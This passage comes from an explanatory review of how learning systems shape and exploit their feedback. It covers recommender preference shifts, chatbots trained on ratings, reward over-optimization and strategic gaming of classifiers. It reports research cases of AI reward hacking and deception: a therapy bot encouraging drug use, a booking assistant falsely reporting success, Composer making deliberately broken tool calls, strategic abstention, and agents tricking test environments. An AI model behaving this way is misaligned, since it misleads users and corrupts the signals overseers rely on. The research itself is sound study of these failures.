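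Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to prevent such changes. They trained a model of users on past interactions, so that a company could estimate how a new policy would change users before deploying it. They then added two terms to the reward. One scores users' choices by their initial preferences, and the other by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A policy that makes people enjoy things they would otherwise have disliked scores poorly on both terms.

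Their simulated users gave these results, with each column scoring the same choices by a different set of preferences:

| Policy | Preferences the policy produced | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users were choosing things that had no value by their original standards. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a business might not accept.

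These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. A real company would have to rely on an estimated model of how users change. The estimated model ranked the policies correctly but scored the harmful one too high, at 2.05 instead of the true −1.09 by the preferences in the last column.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which long-term training would manipulate users. Like the other two simulations, theirs shows that ordinary training methods can find such a strategy when it exists and raises the reward. None of the three shows how often such a strategy would raise the reward with real people.

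### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chatbots can influence the people they talk to, and developers can train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. They then repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and retraining.

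Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it learned to encourage them. A booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error. Another chatbot advised users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

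Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in some runs only 2% of the therapy users would. Their background descriptions usually suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged drug use among these users and gave the others sound advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

A model can earn more reward by treating vulnerable users differently, even if they make up only 2% of users. In a simplified example, suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement, and everyone else only for sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and giving everyone encouragement earns one from 2%, but a model that tells the groups apart earns one from all of them. A smaller vulnerable group reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

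One of two safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that is inaccurate or against their interests. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

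A second model, GPT-4o-mini, also removed harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the filter missed borderline cases, and in the therapy and political settings these were enough to teach the chatbot the harmful behavior. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for the filter to recognize.

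These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the harm did not depend on long-term planning. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. They expect better training methods to change that. The larger Gemma 2 models also became more harmful. No real person took part, so the experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do.

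### Ratings from real conversations

Evidence from real users has appeared since. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It used language models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission.

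The study also included more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings also differed by type of harm among the conversations with signs of actual harm. They were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgment, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. Thumbs-up ratings may therefore penalize harms that people notice before rating, while rewarding false beliefs that they don't notice.

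People choose whether to rate a conversation, so these ratings may not represent all users. The comparison also can't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested more directly what training might reward. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answer to each prompt that scored highest on a *preference model*, which is used to score answers during training. The model was built to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were about as risky as the average answer, so using the model neither reduced the risk nor increased it much. A company that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings would have less protection than this model provides.

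### Experiments on social media feeds

Randomized experiments on social media give better evidence that a system can change what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one.

Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Neither party loyalty nor hostility toward the other party (*affective polarization*) changed significantly.

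Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinions. A small sample doesn't explain this null result, since about 3,800 participants had started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed because people kept following them.

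This may also explain why researchers working with Meta had earlier found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm, so the study could not measure the effect of their first exposure to it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move only posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. The changes lasted a week, after three days without any. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with roughly three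 years of the national trend in polarization. Gauthier and colleagues may have found no such effect because they swapped whole feeds, which differ in many ways besides hostility.

### Looking for a learned strategy

These experiments show that feeds can change people's attitudes, but not that any system learned to change them because doing so raised its reward. X's algorithm may promote conservative posts because users already engage with them, and the change in opinions may be a by-product. The experiment measured the effect of an algorithm that had already been trained, so it provides little evidence about what the training rewarded.

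A learner is rewarded for making people more hostile only if becoming more hostile makes them engage more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. But people who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of what they viewed, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and people who saw fewer liked 4.2%, compared with 5.0%. Differences of this size could be chance in a study of 1,256 people, but a platform with millions of users could detect them and train on them. Even if the differences are real, they may occur because hostile posts attract more likes, not because people who have become more hostile engage more.

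Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition compares the real policy with one trained in a world where recommendations don't change preferences, and nobody can observe that world. A platform could approximate the comparison by training one policy on immediate clicks and another on long-term clicks, then randomly assigning users to one or the other for several months. If the long-term policy got fewer clicks early and more later, that would resemble the pattern in the simulations. But a policy that kept readers' trust by avoiding clickbait would produce the same pattern, so the platform would also have to measure changes in users' preferences.

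### Which changes are wrong

Teachers change what their students enjoy, and a good argument can change what a voter wants. Krueger and colleagues wanted to remove learners' incentive to cause such changes without giving them an incentive to prevent them. But this approach does not address accidental harm. In the 2022 simulation, even the short-sighted recommender pushed users away from their original preferences, though less than the long-term one did.

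Comparing people with how they would have developed on their own catches accidental changes too, but it also counts against a language tutor whose student comes to love French novels. Another approach is to ask whether the person approves, but people can approve before a change and regret it later, or the reverse. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose approval should count, and found problems with all of them:

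| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
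| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must first decide which set is correct |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last option allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, this rules out showing him conspiracy theories, because his original self objects. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, and the rule would block that too. We therefore can't tell manipulation from education by the numbers alone.

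Sharma and colleagues instead judge an interaction by the state in which it leaves someone. By their standard, an interaction is harmful if it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, or makes their judgments or actions less true to their own values. This allows for teaching and honest argument, but counts deception as harmful even when the deceived person is happy with the result. In their data, most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed still held them, so asking those users whether they approved would not have revealed the harm. But the standard is hard to apply because a conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the risk of distortion instead of distortion itself.

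## How the learner exploits its reward signal

A learner can also raise its reward without changing what anyone wants. The news app did this when it favored headlines that leave out the fact readers are looking for. No reward matches the designers' goal exactly, and training strengthens any behavior that scores well, including behavior that does so only because of the mismatch.

### Why results improve before they get worse

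*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a question. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% irrelevant appeal, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
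| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At first the reward looks sound. It ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of the answers. But suppose the system now draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-n sampling*. With these numbers, the averages are:

| Answers drawn | Reward of the answer kept | True quality of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
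| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Drawing four answers mostly replaces B with A, so quality improves. Drawing 64 produces at least one C about 73% of the time, and C is then selected. The reward never falls, so an engineer who watched only the reward would not notice the problem.

This is *over-optimization*. To measure it, a researcher needs the true quality of a huge number of answers, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this with a stand-in. Developers often train chatbots on a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Gao and colleagues let one large reward model play the part of the people, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized a chatbot against the smaller ones. The large model's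 score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. The constant α (alpha) sets the early gain, and β (beta) sets how quickly errors in the smaller reward model eat into it. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted what would happen with as many as 60,000.

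Random noise in the reward isn't enough to make true quality fall. If the reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, then on average half of every gain in reward is real, so quality rises more slowly than the reward but never declines. Quality declines only when errors are concentrated in answers the original model rarely gave, as with C. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that some errors are harmless. For example, a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. A developer could then stop at the peak, but finding it requires measuring true quality, which the proxy was used to avoid.

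More feedback helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimization risks making things worse. To double the safe K, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

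Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chose the comparisons in advance. A live feedback loop keeps collecting new comparisons of its latest policy's answers, which should help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process and found that over-optimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

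### More places for errors

In these experiments, the only thing to exploit is the reward model. A deployed system has more steps between an event and the reward it trains on, which gives the policy more to exploit. The news app records only what happens inside it, so it has no record of a reader who looks elsewhere for the missing fact. If its engineers discard visits on which a page failed to load, the policy isn't penalized for choosing a slow page that fails. The app scores a click as 1 even if the reader closes the story in disgust. It also finalizes today's reward long before a reader cancels next month, so the reward doesn't reflect the cancellation.

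In their discussion of Cursor's Composer, Jackson and colleagues write that the model can learn to exploit every part of the system, from data collection to the reward formula. One of their examples is a model that splits code into artificially small functions because this improves a measure of complexity.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

In their March 2026 account, each five-hour cycle starts with billions of *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, and training uses those rewards to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

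As with Cursor Tab, frequent updates keep the training data current. Jackson and colleagues write that training on an older version's responses would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

An A/B test compared versions of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest but real gains in things users care about. They don't show whether the code was good, since a bad edit also stays in place if nobody notices the problem.

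### Broken tool calls

Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands by making *tool calls*, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call effectively scores 0. Training therefore makes the honest attempt less likely. Because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, the broken call becomes more likely even though it never appears in the training data. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this effect alone can produce them.

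The reward did not penalize broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping them as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, the same as a failed attempt, then a real attempt has a higher expected reward whenever it has any chance of success.

Discarding invalid data was an understandable mistake, though. Engineers can't tell from general principles which filter is safe, and other teams disagree about when to discard data. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trained a web research agent, discarded attempts that ran out of time or space. Counting them as failures instead lowered its scores on all four benchmarks in the comparison. *SWE-Master* (2026) tried excluding similar cut-off attempts for a programming agent, as earlier work had recommended, and the agent's reward fell steadily until training collapsed.

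### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. At one point it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. With the same invented scores, a question earns 0, which is more than the expected reward of any edit with less than a 50% chance of success.

Cursor Tab also earns 0 for making no suggestion, which is what its designers wanted it to do when its confidence was low. But a user who asks Composer for a change and gets a question instead still doesn't have the change after answering, and Composer's reward didn't account for this.

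By this arithmetic, Composer should still have edited whenever success was likely. Jackson and colleagues write that "a particular quirk" of their reward meant the incentive never reversed, and that editing would have dropped precipitously if they had not intervened. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. They don't give the new formula, but a small penalty for each question would work in the simplified version. With a penalty of 0.5, an edit has a higher expected reward than a question whenever its chance of success exceeds 25%. Too large a penalty would bring back the overeager editing that Cursor also wanted to avoid.

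*Better Call Reward* (2026) calls a related behavior in a legal reasoning model "strategic abstention". Between training steps 15 and 45, the model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers also contained more citations and legal jargon.

### Meta's goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers built a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

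| | No weight on Love | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses to safety tests that broke the rules | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. It answered one user's gibberish with a farewell, and said goodbye again each time the user typed more. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

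Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts but could not represent that the user had already decided to leave, so it also rewarded goodbyes in the middle of conversations.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase. If a goodbye really doubled a message's chance of a heart, adding one to another 2% of messages would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

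Before this training, the Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But nobody had trained those versions to raise that score. A proxy can be accurate for ordinary models and still be inaccurate for one that has learned to raise it, just as the reward in the three-answer example looked sound until the system drew enough answers to find C.

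Han and colleagues limited the problem by testing different weights and preferring a moderate one. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit at the natural end of a conversation but not in response to gibberish.

### Version 12

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of chatbots that a different team at Meta built to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team judged the later versions by two measures in week-long A/B tests. *Engagement breadth* tracks how regularly people use the product, and *engagement depth* tracks how much they use it when they do.

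Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement. Version 11, for example, raised depth by 18.2%. Version 12 barely changed breadth (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%, although one of Meta's reward models had predicted that it would do very well. The team routinely used reward models to compare each new version's responses with the previous version's. The model trained on conversations with the public preferred version 12's responses 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for successful versions. The model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time, so it rated version 12 below its predecessor.

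Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 into a region where the reward model was unreliable. The share of responses with emojis had also risen sharply around the same time. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aim for about 60%. They also watch for disagreement between the two reward models, which a team can check before releasing a new version to users.

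The 65% threshold limits how far each update can exploit the reward model, much as a cap on K does. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the threshold and improved engagement again. But the threshold is based on a single failure among eight releases, and another product might need a different number. The team counted version 12 as a failure because engagement fell, so a version that raised engagement by making lonely people dependent on a character would have passed.

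Their reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted only 57% of annotators' choices in the October batch. A version trained on the October data correctly predicted 72%.

### Why Meta stopped short of training on user signals

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but decided against using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question that came before it, so the predicted thumbs-up favors long answers over questions. Cursor had the opposite problem, since its reward favored clarifying questions too much.

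Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, and the goodbyes in the Love study had a closely similar cause. The ratio of positive to negative feedback also differs greatly between some uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model can therefore predict the feedback well by recognizing the type of conversation, without judging the response at all. It can also rely too heavily on how happy the user seemed in earlier turns.

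So the team gave user signals a smaller role. The signals help rank several chatbot responses to the same prompt when the team selects examples for the next round of training. The main reward comes from trained annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues still regard the best use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

Correcting the reward signal doesn't remove every unwanted behavior. When the team hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, which previous versions of it had written.

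### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will complain, so each attempt at reward hacking "essentially becomes a bug report".

There is good evidence that coding agents can exploit simulators by passing tasks without solving them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as finding the original programmer's fix or altering the tests. An agent can't find the original fix for a customer's new bug, because none exists yet. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognizes a simulated environment and tries tricks there.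 Developers can make such shortcuts less effective. *The Verification Horizon* used automated review to look for them, and after the developers hardened the environment, attempts that used shortcuts succeeded less often than average.

Cursor's argument works best when users notice a failure quickly. If Composer's code doesn't run, the programmer usually notices and reacts within the hour, soon enough to affect the reward. But the reaction also has to reach the training data. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but Cursor's filter discarded the example. Training didn't fix either of Cursor's two problems, and engineers had to find the flaws and change the rules.

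The argument also holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and a reward that did so could not be hacked. In the Love study, real users didn't expose the flaw. They gave the most hearts to the version with the most goodbyes, and the researchers found the problem by reading its responses.

Users sometimes prefer a less accurate model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to give one model several personalities, then randomly assigned about 400 people to discuss policy or improve an email with one of them. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept wrong answers. The model stayed accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. Yet people rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than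 the others. They didn't prefer the version told to agree and validate to the one with no special instructions, so training on such ratings might not produce ever more flattery, but it would push a company away from the most accurate version.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, although such responses could harm their judgment. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests followed by praise in real chat logs were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the model for breaking its safety rules. The earlier experiment, in which simulated users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, is an extreme case of users rewarding harmful responses.

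Other harms appear too late for the reward to include them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted, and they slowed later work. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before Composer's real-time training began, so the training didn't cause the decline. But the decline shows how a programmer can be satisfied with each edit while the project gets harder to maintain. A reward based on the first hour would miss this. So would a check on whether edits stay in the code, because it counts complicated code as a success if nobody removes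 it.

Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours to judge finished work. The reward could then cover failures that emerge within a few hours, but the slowdown that He and colleagues measured took months to develop.

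## How people game or attack a learning system

A learning system that never exploits its own reward can still go wrong if people change their behavior in response to the system. Most of these people only want a loan, a job or a higher ranking, but a few try to change what the system learns.

### A loan cutoff as a game

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books at home to help decide whom to admit, but parents who knew this could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this example to introduce what is now a standard model of gaming.

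"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant then decides whether to change the features the rule uses. Changing them takes money or effort, so Contestant does it only if acceptance is worth that much. Jury wants to accept the people who were qualified before they changed anything. Because Jury commits first, its best rule is the one that works best after Contestant has responded.

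Suppose people with credit scores of 600 or more repay their loans and people below 600 don't, so a lender sets its cutoff at 600. Raising a score by one point costs an applicant $1, perhaps in fees for accounts opened only for that purpose, and approval is worth $40. Everyone with a score between 560 and 600 will then pay to reach the cutoff, and the lender will approve many people who won't repay.

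If the lender moves the cutoff to 640, only people above 600 find it worth paying to reach it, so the lender again approves the right people. But a qualified applicant with a score of 610 now has to spend $30 to get an approval that used to be free. If scores are spread evenly, qualified applicants between 600 and 640 spend $20 each on average, half of what approval is worth to them. Raising the cutoff therefore shifts all the spending on gaming from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

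Real rules use many features, and some are easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the difficulty of changing features has a simple structure, as it does here. Without such a structure, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

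### Who pays for a higher cutoff

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, a lender can't improve on the original cutoff's accuracy without increasing this burden. A cutoff between 600 and 640 is a compromise between the lender's losses and the applicants' costs.

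The 640 cutoff also works perfectly only if everyone pays the same price per point. Applicants who pay $2 a point can raise their scores by only 20 points for $40, so the cutoff excludes those who start between 600 and 620, even though they would have repaid. Applicants who pay 50 cents a point can gain 80 points for $40, so they can qualify with a starting score as low as 560.

Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher cutoff would therefore place a larger extra burden on creditworthy Black applicants than on creditworthy white applicants. The scores were real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

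### Gaming and real improvement

In the loan example, a higher score does not improve a person's ability to repay. But some ways of raising a real credit score, such as paying off debt, may make a borrower more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome the lender cares about, from improvement, which changes both.

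It can be hard to know whether a rule encourages improvement or gaming. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if good programmers just happen to contribute more. Data showing that contributors are better programmers fits either explanation. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome.

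A company can't prevent gaming just by dropping every feature that doesn't cause the outcome it predicts. Taking a coding test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but a rule based on test scores can still lead people to improve if studying is the easiest way to raise their scores.

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) treats people's responses to a scoring rule as a source of information. If applicants open extra accounts because a lender rewards it, and they repay no more often than before, the lender learns that the number of accounts doesn't cause repayment. But the lender has to make some bad loans to find out.

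### When retraining chases the applicants

A lender that doesn't know what gaming costs can't calculate the 640 cutoff, but it can retrain on recent loans. With the cutoff at 600, applicants with true scores from 560 to 600 all show up with a score of exactly 600, and nearly all of them default. Retraining therefore raises the cutoff to 601. Applicants with true scores above 561 then pay to reach 601, and the next retraining raises the cutoff again.

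If good and bad loans matter equally and scores are spread evenly, the cutoff stops rising at 620. The applicants who show up at exactly 620 have true scores between 580 and 620, so half of them are qualified, and rejecting them all would turn away as many good loans as bad ones. A cutoff of 640 would work better for the lender because qualified applicants would raise their scores to meet it and the others wouldn't, but the lender can't see this in its data. The 620 cutoff is therefore performatively stable but not the lender's best choice. It is easier on qualified applicants than 640 would be, since those with true scores between 600 and 620 spend an average of $10 and those above 620 spend nothing.

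Whenever applicants find an easier way to game a model, the cycle of gaming and retraining starts again, and with several features it may never end. Suppose a lender finds that people who send many texts have higher incomes, and so rewards texting. Applicants send more texts, texting stops predicting income, and the next model ignores it. Applicants then go back to their old habits, texting predicts income again, and a later model uses it again. Simulations in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) showed that periodic retraining could converge slowly or not at all.

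Companies often retrain their models and keep the rules secret. But Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Some laws also require companies to explain their decisions.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested gaming with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a phone app modeled on lenders in developing countries that score borrowers by how they use their phones.

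The researchers first paid people to change each behavior, to measure how easily they could do it. Each US cent offered per text raised the number sent by about 25 a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. The researchers then used these measurements in a "strategy-robust" rule, which gives less weight to behaviors that are easy to change.

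Participants could then earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some saw only the prize, while others also saw the rule the app used. An ordinary model for predicting high income gave outgoing texts a large negative weight, and the robust model's weight was almost three-quarters smaller. On average across all the targets, revealing the rule made the ordinary models' predictions 23% worse and the robust models' about 8% worse.

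The result supports anticipating gaming when designing a rule, but phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so neither rule could have identified high earners well. The experiment also compared fixed rules over only a few months, so it doesn't show how well the robust rule would hold up as people found new ways to game it over years. Some people also found gaming much easier than others. The researchers estimated that it was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th.

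### Borrowers, authors and couriers

Outside experiments, the evidence that people adapt to algorithms is plentiful but mostly anecdotal. Björkegren and colleagues report that as phone-based lending grew, borrowers commonly learned which behaviors would raise their credit limits. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. This may not be pure gaming, because borrowers with savings may also be more likely to repay. Businesses spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher in search results. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

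People can also organize. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) defines *algorithmic collective action* as a group of a platform's users agreeing on how to change the data they contribute, in order to steer the model that the platform trains. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites research on ride-hailing drivers, Chinese delivery workers and fans who coordinate in their millions. It also cites a mathematical model named after "Decline Now", a campaign in which American food couriers refused low-paid orders so that the app would offer higher pay.

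*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a plan for music fans to promote an artist by reordering their own playlists. Even a small group might succeed. Suppose a streaming service recommends whichever song most often follows the one now playing, and an obscure song appears in only 20 of a million playlists. If 12 of those playlists belong to fans who all place the same track by their favorite artist right after that song, the service will recommend the track to everyone who plays the obscure song, because the fans supply most of the data on what follows it.

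Like feedback poisoning, these campaigns aim to change what a model learns, but the data they produce isn't necessarily misleading. A courier who declines a $3 order really is unwilling to do the job for $3, and couriers who decline together resemble workers bargaining over pay. Miller and colleagues cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over rules that affect them.

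But the method works just as well for people with less sympathetic aims. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* warns that someone who controls many playlists could use it for private gain, or popular artists could use it to increase their exposure. Whether a campaign is fair therefore depends on who is behind it, whether its data are genuine, and who loses when it succeeds.

### What Tay learned

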